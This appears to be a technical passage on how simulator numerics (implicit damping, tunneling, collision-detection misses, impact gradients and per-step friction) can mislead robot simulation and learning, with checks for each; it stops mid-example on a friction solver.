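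### A rule that keeps the sign of growth

The trapezoidal rule averages the rates of change at the start and end of the step. Its multiplier is

$$\frac{2 + h\lambda}{2 - h\lambda},$$

and the magnitude is below 1 exactly when $\sigma$ is negative. Decaying modes decay and growing modes grow, at any step size. The rule is A-stable but not L-stable, because the multiplier approaches −1 for very stiff modes. In the damper example it is −0.82, so the simulated body reverses direction at every step and loses only 18% of its speed each time. This ringing can look like chattering in the contact when it is purely numerical.

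Electrical grid simulations have the same problem when a circuit breaker opens. *BDF2-Based Integration for Electromagnetic Transients Simulation in Modern Power Systems* (La Seta, Wiest and Riege, 2026) shows voltages that ring in a triangular pattern after the switch. The paper recommends BDF2, an L-stable method that estimates the rate of change from the last three states. BDF2 removes the ringing but also damps real oscillations, so the paper advises at least 20 steps per cycle of the fastest motion of interest, compared with 10 for the trapezoidal rule. On a power line with a resonance at 468 Hz, BDF2 needed a step of 0.1 ms to preserve oscillations that the trapezoidal rule reproduced at 0.2 ms. The paper's timing test doesn't establish which method is faster, because the commercial trapezoidal program took 79 or 171 ms depending on the compiler, while the researchers' own BDF2 code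 took 111 ms. Siemens, which employs all three researchers, has applied for a patent on this use of BDF2.

BDF2 can also hide growth, but much less of it. For small $h\omega$, it hides growth rates up to about $h^3\omega^4/4$. In the 10 Hz example with a 2 ms step, that is 0.03 per second, compared with 4 per second for implicit Euler.

### Hyperstability in power grids

Power engineers use the term "hyperstability" for instability that the integrator hides. They have studied it closely because blackouts can unfold over minutes, and large implicit steps make such long simulations practical. Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2022) warn in *An Approach for Fast Cascading Failure Simulation in Dynamic Models of Power Systems* that when an oscillation is unstable, implicit Euler converges to the equilibrium that the real system would leave.

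In a follow-up, *A Method for Parallelized Fast Dynamic Cascading Failure Simulation of Power System*, Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues show how this can change a prediction. They simulated the Polish grid, with 2,383 connection points and 327 generators, and in one test gave some generators negative damping partway through a chain of failures. The trapezoidal rule, their reference, predicted a loss of 92% of customer demand, with 35 lines and three generators out of service. Implicit Euler, which ran about 250 times faster, predicted a loss of 18%, with ten lines and no generators out. The test is artificial because the instability was added by hand, but it isolates the integrator's effect.

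The proposed remedy keeps implicit Euler and adds an eigenvalue check. After each failure, the program runs implicit Euler until the simulation settles, linearizes the model at the resulting equilibrium and looks for growing oscillations. If it finds any, it identifies the generators involved, applies the grid's protection scheme and repeats the simulation from that point. In the unstable test, this produced the same losses as the reference. Across 500 random failures, the method was on average about 35 times faster than the trapezoidal rule, and nearly the same lines failed.

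Hyperstability can also depend on the disturbance, so agreement with a reference on one disturbance doesn't rule it out on another. Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri, in *Analysis of Backward Euler Method in Presence of Saturation Nonlinearity and Applications*, simulated a small grid with six connection points and a limit on the current that one converter could draw. When a rise in load lasted two seconds, the grid recovered, and implicit Euler agreed with the reference at two step-size settings. When the rise lasted four seconds, the converter's voltage collapsed. Implicit Euler reproduced the collapse at the tighter setting, but at the looser one, which allowed larger steps, it settled at the unstable equilibrium.

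An implicit integrator can also diverge when the exact solution settles. Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri prove that this happens with large steps in some systems with a saturation limit, and they call it hyperinstability. A-stability does not rule it out because the definition covers only the linear test equation. Robot motors also saturate, so the warning applies beyond power grids. *Stability of the Theta Method for Systems with Multiple Time-Delayed Variables* (2024) shows that the trapezoidal rule, though A-stable, can also become unstable when a model contains several delayed variables.

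More often the integrator only exaggerates stability. Tzounas, Dassios and Milano (2022), in *Small-Signal Stability Analysis of Numerical Integration Methods*, measured the effect by comparing each model's eigenvalues with those of the simulated system. In a standard test grid with nine connection points, the main oscillation had a frequency of 1.2 Hz and a damping ratio of 2.21%. At a step of 50 ms, the methods changed that ratio as follows:

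| Method | Change in damping ratio (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | −18.5 |
| Implicit Euler | +18.2 |
| Trapezoidal rule | −0.05 |
| BDF2 | +0.9 |

With implicit Euler, a barely damped oscillation therefore appeared to have a damping ratio of about 20%. Implicit Euler needed a 2 ms step to keep the extra damping of every mode below one percentage point, while BDF2 could use a 51 ms step. Both grids that Tzounas and colleagues tested were stable, so the tests showed excess damping but no hidden instability. But the hidden-growth condition implies that implicit Euler with a 50 ms step would also hide a growth rate of up to 1.5 per second at that frequency.

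### Integrators in current robot simulators

Robot simulators rarely apply implicit Euler to everything. Which growing oscillations they can hide depends on which forces they evaluate at the end of the step. MuJoCo's manual lists five options:

| Integrator | Forces treated implicitly |
|---|---|
| Euler | Joint damping |
| implicitfast (recommended) | Most velocity-dependent forces, but not contacts or, for jointed bodies, the forces that arise from rotation |
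| implicit | Velocity-dependent forces, including those from rotation, but not contacts |
| discrete (September 2026) | Stiffness and damping of joints, tendons and soft bodies; position servos; fluid drag; contacts and other constraints |
| RK4 | None |

Only the discrete option is implicit in position, and an integrator's treatment of position determines whether it can hide growth on a spring. For example, a mass $m$ on a spring with natural frequency $\omega$ may also be subject to a destabilizing force $cv$, which pushes in the direction of motion. If the integrator computes the spring force from the old position, each step multiplies the squared amplitude by $1 + hc/m$ when it computes the destabilizing force from the old velocity, or by $1/(1 - hc/m)$ when it uses the new velocity. Both factors exceed 1 as long as $hc/m$ is below 1, so the growth stays visible.

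The discrete integrator treats the spring implicitly but excludes destabilizing terms from the implicit part. Applying its update rule to the same mass gives

$$\frac{1 + hc/m}{1 + h^2\omega^2}.$$

The true oscillation grows at a rate of $c/2m$, but the simulated one decays if that rate is below $h\omega^2/2$. For a 10 Hz oscillation and a 2 ms step, this limit is again about 4 per second. According to MuJoCo's manual, the integrator adds damping, and the excess damping in contacts disappears as the step shrinks.

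One of MuJoCo's own example models, a complicated pendulum, diverges quickly with the Euler and implicitfast integrators, loses energy with implicit, and conserves energy well with RK4. A user who tried only implicit might conclude that the pendulum had friction.

DART solves contacts implicitly at the velocity level and can treat joint springs and damping implicitly. ArtiSynth, a biomechanics simulator, uses a form of implicit Euler by default. The integrator may also belong to a different program from the one the user works with. For example, Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes how the Newton physics engine passes its models to MuJoCo's solver.

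### The case for numerical damping

Many contact simulations would fail without numerical damping. For example, a 1 kg body on a steel contact with a stiffness of 10 million N/m vibrates at about 500 Hz. With a 2 ms step, semi-implicit Euler is far beyond its stability limit and the simulation diverges. The trapezoidal rule keeps the body vibrating indefinitely. Implicit Euler cuts the amplitude to 16% in one step, and the body rests on the surface as it should.

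Resolving that vibration with 20 steps per cycle would take a step of 0.1 ms and 20 times as many steps. The extra detail matters little for whether a robot can stand, because a real contact would also damp the vibration quickly. But the same rule also damps a 10 Hz oscillation of the leg, and that oscillation may determine whether the robot works. Numerical damping is defensible for modes that are too fast to matter and that the real machine also damps. For any slower mode, someone has to check how much damping the integrator adds.

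### Comparing eigenvalues with the simulation

The check compares the growth that the continuous model predicts with the growth in the simulation:

1. Let the simulation settle into the state in question, such as a robot standing on both feet. As in the Polish grid study, this state may be an unstable equilibrium that the integrator has made look stable.
2. Linearize the continuous model there, including the controller. Change each position and velocity slightly and record how every rate of change responds.
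3. Compute the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A positive real part means that the model is unstable.
4. Disturb the simulated robot slightly and measure the amplitude at two peaks, $a_1$ and then $a_2$, a time $t$ apart. The simulated growth rate is $\ln(a_2/a_1)/t$.

If the model predicts growth and the simulation decays, the integrator is the main suspect. For implicit Euler, the expected rate is

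$$\tilde{\sigma} = -\frac{1}{2h}\ln\left[(1 - h\sigma)^2 + h^2\omega^2\right].$$

In the earlier example, with a true growth rate of 3 per second at 10 Hz, the formula gives −0.95 per second. A measured rate close to that would confirm that implicit Euler caused the discrepancy. A very different rate would point to another cause, such as friction that the linearized model left out.

The disturbance should have the shape of the suspected mode. Otherwise, motions that decay faster may dominate the measurement. That shape should come from the continuous model, because integrators can also change which parts move together in a mode. *Mode-Shape Deformation of Power System DAEs by Time-Domain Integration Methods* (2023) measures this effect in power grids.

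MuJoCo's discrete integrator would hide the instability again in the second step. The acceleration it reports is the change in velocity over one step divided by $h$, which already contains the numerical damping, so linearizing it would give the eigenvalues of the simulation. Switching to one of the other integrators for this calculation avoids this. The model also needs to include sensor delays and the zero-order hold, since either can cause the oscillation.

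Tzounas and colleagues do this without a trial run. They compute the eigenvalues $z$ of the simulator's one-step update and convert them to continuous rates with $\tilde{\lambda} = \ln(z)/h$. The difference between $\tilde{\lambda}$ and $\lambda$ shows how much the integrator distorts each mode, and repeating the calculation at several step sizes gives the largest acceptable step. They found that a power grid's modes change little between operating conditions, so engineers need not repeat the analysis often. But a robot's modes can change abruptly when a foot lands, so each combination of contacts needs its own check.

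Linearization describes only small motions, so it can miss instability that appears once a motor saturates. A walking robot also has no resting state to linearize around. In that case, a smaller time step can expose growth that implicit Euler hides. At 1 ms, the same 10 Hz oscillation would grow at a rate of about 1 per second in the simulation instead of decaying.

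## Stopping bodies from passing through obstacles between steps

Most simulators check for contact only in the states they compute. If a body moves from one side of a wall to the other without overlapping it in any of those states, no contact force acts and the body passes through, an error called tunneling. Energy balances and eigenvalue checks don't reveal tunneling, because the body keeps its energy and starts no oscillation. The soft robots that vibrated across the floor exploited a milder version, in which cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact.

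### A ball and a thin wall

Suppose a ball of radius 2 cm flies at 20 m/s straight at a wall 1 cm thick, and the physics step is 10 ms. The ball moves 20 cm per step. It overlaps the wall only while its center covers 5 cm, which is the wall's thickness plus the ball's diameter. Whether a step lands in those 5 cm depends on the starting phase, meaning how far the ball is from the wall at the last step before it arrives. From three phases in four, no step does. For a ball of radius $r$ at speed $v$ and a wall of thickness $w$, an overlapping sample is certain only if

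$$vh \le w + 2r.$$

Here that requires a step of 2.5 ms or less.

An overlapping sample still doesn't guarantee that the ball stays on its own side of the wall. Many contact rules push an overlapping body toward the nearest surface. *Refine Where It Matters* (2026), which simulates the handling of soft objects, uses such a rule. If the ball's center has passed the wall's mid-plane, the far surface is nearer, so the rule would push the ball out on that side. To guarantee a sample before the center reaches the mid-plane, the step must be half as long, 1.25 ms.

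| Physics step | No overlapping sample | First overlap before the mid-plane | First overlap past the mid-plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 ms | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2.5 ms | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 ms | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 10 ms, then, the wall stops the ball from one phase in eight.

With penalty contact, the wall can even speed the ball up. If the ball weighs 0.1 kg, the contact spring needs a stiffness of at least 64,000 N/m to stop it before the wall's mid-plane. With a step of 2 ms, which is within the stability limit for that spring, the ball can already be just past the mid-plane when the simulation first detects overlap. The spring then pushes the ball toward the far side with 1,600 N for a whole step, adding 32 m/s to its speed. The energy balance at least shows this error.

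Robots rarely move at 20 m/s, but their parts can be thinner. With a 5 ms step, a fingertip of radius 5 mm can pass through a 2 mm sheet undetected at any speed above 2.4 m/s, and at half that speed its center can end a step past the sheet's mid-plane. The condition also assumes a head-on hit. A ball that clips the edge of a wall may overlap it for only a millimeter of travel or less, so no fixed step is short enough to detect every grazing contact.

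If a policy gains from being on the far side of an obstacle, training can find an arrival time, relative to the simulation steps, that lets it pass through, as with the bounces that gained energy. For the ball, arriving 2.5 ms earlier or later can turn any hit into a miss.

### Substepping

The obvious defense is a smaller step, but reducing it from 10 ms to 1.25 ms for the ball takes eight times as many steps. Even then, the smaller step guarantees that bodies won't pass through obstacles only if they move no faster, and the obstacles are no thinner, than the user expected. Kurtz and Castro point out that a dropped object or a failed grasp can cause faster motion than anyone planned for.

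*Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to take small steps with little extra computing time. A constraint solver usually repeats its corrections many times within one large step. Macklin and colleagues instead divided the step into many substeps and ran one round of corrections in each. On a cloth of 150,000 particles, 30 rounds in one step took 12.4 ms of computing per frame. With 30 substeps, each frame took 13.5 ms and the cloth stretched far less. It stretched less because the position error of one step shrinks with the square of the step size, as it did for the mass on a spring.

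But the method needs so little computation because it runs collision detection only once per frame. Before the substeps begin, the program uses each body's current velocity to project its path over the whole frame, and creates contacts for anything on that path or within a set margin of it. This would catch a ball flying freely toward a wall, but might miss one that another body deflects toward the wall halfway through the frame. Macklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a collision has to wait for the next frame, and by then the ball may have passed through a thin wall. Someone who finds "30 substeps" in a simulator's settings therefore needs to know how many of them include collision detection.

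With small substeps, penetration correction also pushes bodies apart faster, because the solver clears an overlap in less time. A 1 cm overlap produces a separation speed of 1 m/s with a single 10 ms step and 30 m/s when that step is split into 30 substeps. Macklin and colleagues cap this speed, much as PhysX does.

An integrator that adjusts its own step size helps, but a body can still pass through a wall between steps. Kurtz and Castro's integrator estimates the next state twice and shortens the step when the two estimates disagree. It compares only positions, because velocities jump at every impact and would force tiny steps, while the error from one body passing through another appears in the positions. If both estimates miss the collision, they agree and the estimated error is zero. The method also lets the user set a maximum step, which should be set using the tunneling condition when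 obstacles are thin.

### Swept volumes

Continuous collision detection checks a body's path between two steps as well as its positions at those steps. In its simplest form, the program builds the region the body sweeps out during the step and tests whether that region touches anything. For the ball, this region is a capsule 4 cm wide with its end centers 20 cm apart. It touches the wall for every starting position from which the ball would otherwise have jumped across.

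If the region swept by a body contains every position along its path and touches nothing, the body hits no fixed obstacles during the step. Checking this adds a moderate amount of computation, because capsules and similar shapes are easy to test, but the larger regions overlap more of their neighbors and trigger more detailed tests. A swept region also doesn't record when the body was at each position. If two robots pass through the same doorway one after the other within a step, their swept regions overlap, and the test reports a collision that never took place, called a ghost collision.

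A collision test described as "continuous" can also miss collisions. *Hardware-Accelerated Ray Tracing for Discrete and Continuous Collision Detection on GPUs* (2024) describes fast collision tests for robots. Its test of single poses catches all penetrating collisions except the 0.07% lost to rounding. Its continuous, or swept, test detects a moving sphere only where it touches the edges of the triangles that make up an obstacle's surface, so it would miss a small sphere passing through the middle of a large triangle.

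### Conservative advancement

Another method moves the bodies forward only while a collision is impossible. If two bodies are a distance $d$ apart and cannot approach each other faster than $\mu$, they cannot touch before a time $d/\mu$ has passed. The program advances them by that time, measures the distance again and repeats until the distance falls below a tolerance or the step ends. Brian Mirtich introduced this method in 1996 for rigid convex bodies, and others extended it to jointed bodies and arbitrary triangle meshes.

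For example, a body approaches a wall at 20 m/s from 10 cm away. Because the body also spins, the program can only establish that its closing speed is at most 25 m/s. The first advance lasts 4 ms and leaves a gap of 2 cm. The second lasts 0.8 ms and leaves 4 mm. Each advance leaves a fifth of the previous gap, so after five advances the body is 0.03 mm from the wall.

The method never overshoots the contact if the distances and the speed bound are correct. But it calculates a distance in every round, and near misses take many rounds. If the bound ignores the direction of motion, a body sliding along a wall at 20 m/s, 1 mm away from it, advances only 0.04 ms per round, so a single 10 ms step takes 250 distance calculations.

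### Solving for the time of impact

Simulators usually represent surfaces as meshes of triangles. If every corner of every triangle moves in a straight line during the step, two meshes can first touch only where a corner meets a triangle or an edge meets another edge. In both cases, four points lie in one plane at the moment of contact. Setting the volume spanned by these moving points to zero gives a cubic equation in time. The program solves the equation, discards any root at which the corner and triangle, or the two edges, lie in one plane without touching, and returns the earliest remaining root as the time of impact.

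If the ball's surface is 7.5 cm from the wall at the start of the step, dividing that distance by the ball's speed shows that it hits after 3.75 ms.

In exact arithmetic, the cubic method would catch every collision between straight-line paths, but computers have to round the roots, which are usually irrational. If the shapes move within one plane, the equation holds at every instant, so its roots can't be used to find where the shapes touch.

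A slower alternative avoids solving for roots. It writes the gap between the two shapes as a function of time and of two numbers that locate a point on each shape, then computes a box containing every value the gap can take during the step. If the box excludes zero, no collision is possible. Otherwise the program halves the range of one of these three variables and tests both halves, repeating until the remaining pieces are very small. Widening each box by the largest possible rounding error makes the test conservative, so it never misses a collision but may report some that don't occur.

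### How often the tests miss

Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*, compared these methods on about 60 million tests. They built some 27,000 of them by hand to cover awkward cases and took the rest from simulations, one of which shows a golf ball striking a flat wall at high speed. A symbolic algebra program that takes several seconds per test supplied the correct answers. For the tests from simulations, about 59 million in all, the results include:

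| Method | Missed collisions | False collisions | Time per test, corner–triangle / edge–edge (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic equation, ordinary arithmetic | 7,501 | 0 | 7.5 / 0.23 |
| Root parity, exact arithmetic | 7 | 0 | 1,085 / 1,469 |
| Bernstein sign classification | 27 | 27,608 | 34 / 13 |
| TightCCD | 0 | 177,915 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Interval bisection (1992) | 0 | 73 | 116 / 216 |
| Wang and colleagues' bisection | 0 | 19 | 0.74 / 0.78 |

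The cubic method, which many simulators use, missed about one collision per 8,000 tests. At that rate, a training run with 590 million physics steps, like the one by Rudin and colleagues, would have about 75,000 misses if it ran one such test per step. The comparison is loose, because most of the benchmark's scenes involve deformable bodies and robot simulators often use simpler shapes with other tests, but it shows that an optimizer would have many chances to find a rare miss.

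Root parity fails because it determines only whether the number of collisions in a step is odd or even, so it cannot distinguish two collisions from none. The exact version is slow partly because Wang and colleagues wrote it for correctness rather than speed.

Their own method refines interval bisection by using tighter boxes and handling rounding with less computation. It missed no collisions and took about three times as long, on average, as the fastest method that misses some. Collision testing is only part of the work in a simulation step, so the extra time is reasonable when a single miss matters.

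In a follow-up, *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection*, Belgrod, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested the whole procedure, including the rough filter that runs first. This filter, called the broad phase, puts a box around each part's motion and passes on only the pairs whose boxes overlap. It should never discard a real collision, because the later exact test cannot recover a discarded pair. Yet six of the public implementations they tested discarded some, even with every box enlarged by 1%. At least two of the six, both for graphics processors, stored candidate pairs in a fixed-length list and apparently ignored any that did not fit.

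Belgrod and colleagues also tested additive continuous collision detection, a newer form of conservative advancement whose developers had claimed that rounding would not affect it. It missed 2,470 collisions in a scene with cloth in a funnel and 258,080 in a scene with many moving spheres, but none in the other three scenes. They suspect that the misses came from rounding in the square roots of the distance calculation. Their own bisection method for graphics processors missed none. A later paper, *Barrier-Augmented Lagrangian for GPU-based Elastodynamic Contact* (2024), reports that rounding can place the computed time of impact after the true one, and adds a safeguard against it.

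### Lost time and speculative contacts

According to *Convex Collision-Free Regions* (2026), simulators historically used the time of impact to limit the step of the whole simulation. All bodies advance to the first impact, the simulator resolves it, and a new step begins. This keeps the timing right, but a scene with hundreds of impacts per step becomes very slow, and a ball settling on the floor can bounce at ever shorter intervals and nearly halt the simulation.

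A rule that takes less computation moves only the colliding body to its point of contact and leaves it there until the next step. The ball that hits after 3.75 ms then loses the remaining 6.25 ms of motion, during which it would have traveled 12.5 cm. A ball that rattles in a narrow gap and hits something in every step loses about half its time, so it moves in slow motion. A policy that has to catch the ball therefore has more time to react than it would on a real robot.

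Speculative contacts avoid both problems by acting before the bodies touch. If the gap is $\phi$ and the bodies approach at speed $v_c$, the solver requires

$$v_c \le \frac{\phi}{h}.$$

The ball, 7.5 cm from the wall, may then approach at no more than 7.5 m/s. The solver immediately slows it from 20 m/s, and it reaches the wall exactly at the end of the step. The bodies cannot pass through each other if the program creates the contact in time, the solver satisfies it fully and the surface is flat. This method adds one constraint for each nearby pair and needs no search for the time of impact. However, the ball hits the wall at 7.5 m/s instead of 20 m/s, so a bounce computed from that speed would be far too weak.

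Because the solver treats the surface as an endless plane, it produces ghost collisions near edges. Suppose the ball is about to pass 1 cm above the top edge of a thin plate. At the start of the step, its center is 10 cm short of the edge and 3 cm above it. The gap to the edge is 8.4 cm and the ball is closing it at 19.2 m/s, so the solver cuts the closing speed to 8.4 m/s by pushing the ball back and up. The ball's forward speed falls from 20 to 9.7 m/s, and it gains 3.1 m/s upward, even though it would never have touched the plate. The ball loses energy overall, so checking the energy balance would not reveal the error. But a legged robot could in principle use such a contact to push off where there is no surface.

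### Barriers that forbid intersection

Barrier methods rule out overlap altogether. The best known is Incremental Potential Contact, or IPC, which Minchen Li and colleagues published in 2020. It finds the new positions $x$ by minimizing one function, which *An Efficient Multilevel Preconditioned Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Method for Incremental Potential Contact* (2026) writes as

$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - \tilde{x})^\top M (x - \tilde{x}) + h^2 \Psi(x) + B(x) + D(x).$$

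Here $\tilde{x}$ is where the bodies would go if only outside forces such as gravity acted, $M$ contains their masses, $\Psi$ is elastic energy, $D$ represents friction and $B$ is the barrier. The barrier is zero when two surfaces are more than a small distance $\hat{d}$ apart, and it rises to infinity as the distance between them goes to zero.

The barrier alone would not stop the ball. The ball's target $\tilde{x}$ lies beyond the wall, where the barrier is zero again and the function is lower than anywhere on the near side, so a solver that jumped across would find a minimum there. IPC prevents this by running continuous collision detection inside the solver. Each time the solver proposes new positions, the test finds how far the bodies can move toward them without touching, and the solver moves them no farther. This keeps every intermediate state, as well as the final one, free of intersections.

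*Refine Where It Matters* keeps a barrier but leaves out this test because it models only contact between soft and rigid objects. By the argument above, its soft objects could cross a thin obstacle in one step.

The guarantee also depends on the test catching every collision. Wang and colleagues show an IPC simulation in which one missed collision made the bodies stick together unnaturally, after which the simulation failed. IPC also cannot repair an overlap. *S4R* (2026), which separates overlapping rigid bodies, explains that the barrier depends on plain distance, which cannot distinguish inside from outside, and that the collision test can only preserve a separation that already exists. An IPC simulation must therefore start with no overlaps.

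IPC requires much more computation than an ordinary contact solver. The standard collision test sets one limit for the whole scene, so a single tight contact restricts how far every other body can move. The method in the *Multilevel* paper computes separate limits for different regions instead. The barrier can also push on surfaces that are merely close together. According to *Robust and Efficient Penetration-Free Elastodynamics without Barriers* (2025), a newer barrier called the Geometric Contact Potential avoids these spurious forces when $\hat{d}$ is large. Robot simulators have begun to adopt IPC, and *IsaacIPC* (2026) uses it for contact-rich tasks.

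The first two terms of $E$ are equivalent to implicit Euler. IPC therefore adds the same numerical damping, which may hide an unstable vibration even in a simulation that excludes tunneling.

### The path between computed states

All of these tests examine a path that the program draws between two computed states. The exact solution of the model's equations may follow another. Most tests assume that each corner of a mesh moves in a straight line, and in a rotating body it moves along an arc. If a point at distance $R$ from the axis turns through an angle $\theta$ in one step, the arc bulges beyond the straight line by about

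$$\frac{R\theta^2}{8}.$$

Over a 10 ms step, the tip of a 50 cm rod turning at 20 radians per second follows an arc that bulges up to 2.5 mm beyond the straight line between its starting and ending positions. A wire in that gap would stop the real rod, but a collision test that moves the tip along the straight line would report a clear path, even with no rounding error.

Wang and colleagues mention tests that follow curved paths or true rotations, which remove this error. But the computed states at both ends of the step also contain the integrator's error, which no collision test corrects. A force that changes within the step, such as a brief contact with another body, can also bend the true path in ways that can't be detected from the states at either end. A bound on the acceleration would limit how far the true path can stray, and the safety margins between samples discussed later are based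 on such a bound.

### Planners that check only waypoints

A trajectory planner computes a path for a robot before it moves, usually as a list of poses called waypoints. Many planners test the waypoints for collisions and assume the motion between them is safe. The ball's condition also applies here, with the distance between waypoints in place of $vh$.

Planners that optimize the path are especially prone to producing paths that cross obstacles between waypoints. They typically minimize a combination of path length and a penalty for waypoints in collision. A path with one waypoint on each side of a thin wall avoids the penalty and is shorter than a detour, so the optimizer favors it.

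TrajOpt, a planner that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2013, instead applies its collision penalty to the volume between waypoints. For each link of the robot, it forms the convex hull of the link's shapes at two successive waypoints, which is the smallest convex region that contains both. If the hull comes too close to an obstacle, the penalty pushes both waypoints away from it. This catches collisions between waypoints for links that move without turning, and it allows widely spaced waypoints, which reduces computing time.

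A turning link bulges out of the hull by up to $R\theta^2/8$, and waypoints are often much farther apart than physics steps. If a 50 cm link turns by one radian between waypoints, the bulge is about 6 cm. The planner then needs either more waypoints or a margin of that size around the obstacles. TrajOpt can also return a path that collides, because it only penalizes collisions, so the finished path needs a separate check.

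When obstacles move, errors in the predicted path can matter more than the gaps between samples. *ColNav* (2026) compared several collision tests for a mobile robot that predicted the paths of moving obstacles by assuming constant velocity. In one scenario, the obstacles did not follow the predicted paths. A swept test that checked every instant of those paths, with a fixed safety band around them, missed 12.2% of the collisions. A test that checked only sampled times, but widened the band with the length of the prediction, missed almost none and had a similar rate of false alarms.

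### Wrong gradients at impact

Differentiable simulators compute both the motion and its gradient, which is how much the result changes when a starting condition or control setting changes slightly. An optimizer can follow this gradient instead of trying many variations. Hu, Anderson and colleagues (2019), who introduced the programming language *DiffTaichi* for such simulators, found that a simulator can compute a collision almost perfectly and still return a gradient with the wrong sign.

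Their example is a ball that moves straight down at speed $v$, without gravity, and bounces off the floor at the same speed. If it starts at height $y_0$, then after a total time $t$ it has risen to

$$y = vt - y_0.$$

A ball that starts 1 cm lower reaches the floor sooner and ends 1 cm higher, so the gradient is −1.

A simulator that checks for contact once per step reverses the velocity at the first step $k$ in which the ball touches the floor. After $N$ steps the height is

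$$y_N = y_0 + vh(N - 2k).$$

A small change in $y_0$ leaves the whole number $k$ unchanged, so the gradient is +1. If the starting height rises enough to delay the impact by one step, the final height drops by $2vh$. A plot of final height against starting height is therefore a sawtooth that climbs by $vh$ along each tooth before dropping. Its overall slope is −1, which is correct, but its slope at almost every point is +1. Smaller steps shrink the teeth without changing either slope.

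An optimizer set to maximize the ball's final height would therefore raise the ball's starting point, and the ball would end lower. In a discretization exploit the search finds a false success, but here it fails. This problem does not affect reinforcement learning as Rudin and colleagues used it, because their method estimates improvements from the scores of many trials without differentiating the simulator.

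Hu and colleagues fixed the gradient by computing the time of impact. The simulator moves the ball to the floor, reverses its velocity and lets it travel for the rest of the step, so its height at the end of the step depends on when it hit the floor. Over five repetitions, this change greatly improved the training of robot controllers in both a mass-spring simulator and a rigid-body simulator. The simulated motion hardly changed, and a controller trained with the time of impact also worked in the simulator without it, so watching the motion would not have exposed the faulty gradient.

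Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) help explain why the error is easy to miss in their survey of differentiable simulation, *Same Physics, Different Gradients*. The value +1 is the correct derivative of the program's computation. It is wrong only for the continuous motion, whose derivative also depends on how the moment of impact shifts. They add that corrections for the moment of impact work for isolated, clean hits, but grazing contacts and simultaneous impacts need separate treatment.

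The usual way to check a gradient is to change the input very slightly and rerun the simulation, but here that would give the same wrong value. With a speed of 1 m/s and a step of 1 ms, the teeth are 1 mm wide, so a change of 0.01 mm nearly always stays on one tooth. A change of 2 cm spans twenty teeth and gives a slope close to −1. The change used to check a gradient through contact should therefore be several times larger than the distance a body moves in one step.

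## Judging gaits that vibrate at the control rate

When a foot touches the ground, a simulator has to work out whether it grips or slides. Most simulators do this once per physics step, using a single friction impulse for the whole step. A policy that changes the load on the foot at the same rate can sometimes move the foot in a way that violates the law of friction. The resulting gait looks like shivering, with joints that reverse direction at every control step. Some real machines also travel by shivering, so nobody can tell from a video alone whether such a gait is an exploit.

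### Friction, one step at a time

Coulomb's law limits the friction force $f_t$ to a fixed multiple of the normal force $f_n$, the force that presses the surfaces together:

$$\|f_t\| \le \mu f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A foot sticks if friction below the limit can hold it in place. If it slides, friction equals the limit and opposes the motion. The forces the law allows form a cone, called the friction cone, around the direction perpendicular to the ground.

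A simulator applies this law to a whole step at once. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, start from the free velocity $v_f$, the velocity that the foot would have at the end of the step without contact forces. For a single foot of mass $m$ that moves along a line and receives a normal impulse $\gamma_n$, the law becomes

$$v^+ = v_f - \operatorname{sign}(v_f)\,\min\!\left(|v_f|,\ \frac{\mu\gamma_n}{m}\right).$$

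If the friction limit is large enough, the foot ends the step at rest. Otherwise friction only slows it. With several contacts, the force at each one depends on the forces at all the others, and simulators simplify the problem to solve it quickly.

One simplification replaces the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid. In *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues reimplemented the main contact methods in one program to compare them. With the pyramid, a cube that should have slid in a straight line drifted sideways. In the version they describe, friction along the pyramid's corners can be 41% stronger than Coulomb's law allows. Genesis, a newer robot simulator, also uses a pyramid, which makes friction depend slightly on direction, according to *Rigid Collision Resolution* in its documentation.

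MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics simulator, keep the round cone but relax the rule that a separating contact exerts no force, so sliding objects hover. Beker and colleagues show that a foot sliding at speed $v$ must also rise at $\mu v$, and that the ground can keep pushing on it across a gap of $h\mu v$. With $\mu = 0.5$ and a time step $h$ of 5 ms, that gap is 0.5 mm for a foot slipping at 0.2 m/s. This effect made a sliding cube bounce in Le Lidec and colleagues' tests. Checking the energy balance won't catch the error because, apart from penetration correction, the relaxed solver computes the forces that leave the least kinetic energy. It can therefore redirect motion upward but can't add energy.

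Regularized friction replaces the abrupt switch between sticking and sliding with a force that grows with sliding speed until it reaches the Coulomb limit. If the force grows linearly and reaches the limit at 1 cm/s, a foot that has to resist 80% of the limit creeps at 0.8 cm/s for as long as the load lasts. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) describes such a smooth approximation in Drake and notes that MuJoCo's regularization can cause unphysical behavior during slip. Creep is a modeling error, so smaller time steps won't necessarily remove it.

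Finally, many solvers stop before they converge. Projected Gauss–Seidel (PGS) repeatedly goes through the contacts, correcting each one while holding the others fixed. Le Lidec and colleagues list it as the default in Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART. Bullet's version may reach its iteration limit and return an unconverged answer. In an extreme test, Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, and PGS had not converged after 10,000 iterations. A heavy torso on light feet poses a milder form of the same problem.

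### A foot that slides when it should stick

Solvers often start from the previous step's contact forces, because most contacts change little between steps. If the solver then stops too early, its answer still contains part of the old forces. A policy that alternates the load on a foot can exploit this.

In one example, a 1 kg foot has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the physics step is 5 ms, and the policy outputs a new action at every step. In the first step, the leg pushes the foot forward with 16 N and presses it down so that the ground carries 40 N. In the second, the leg supports the foot's full weight, so the ground carries no load, and the leg doesn't push the foot forward. These two steps then repeat.

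Under Coulomb's law, the foot never moves. Friction can resist up to 20 N in the loaded step, and the leg pushes with only 16 N. In the unloaded step, nothing pushes the foot.

Now suppose that the solver calculates the friction limit from the previous step's load:

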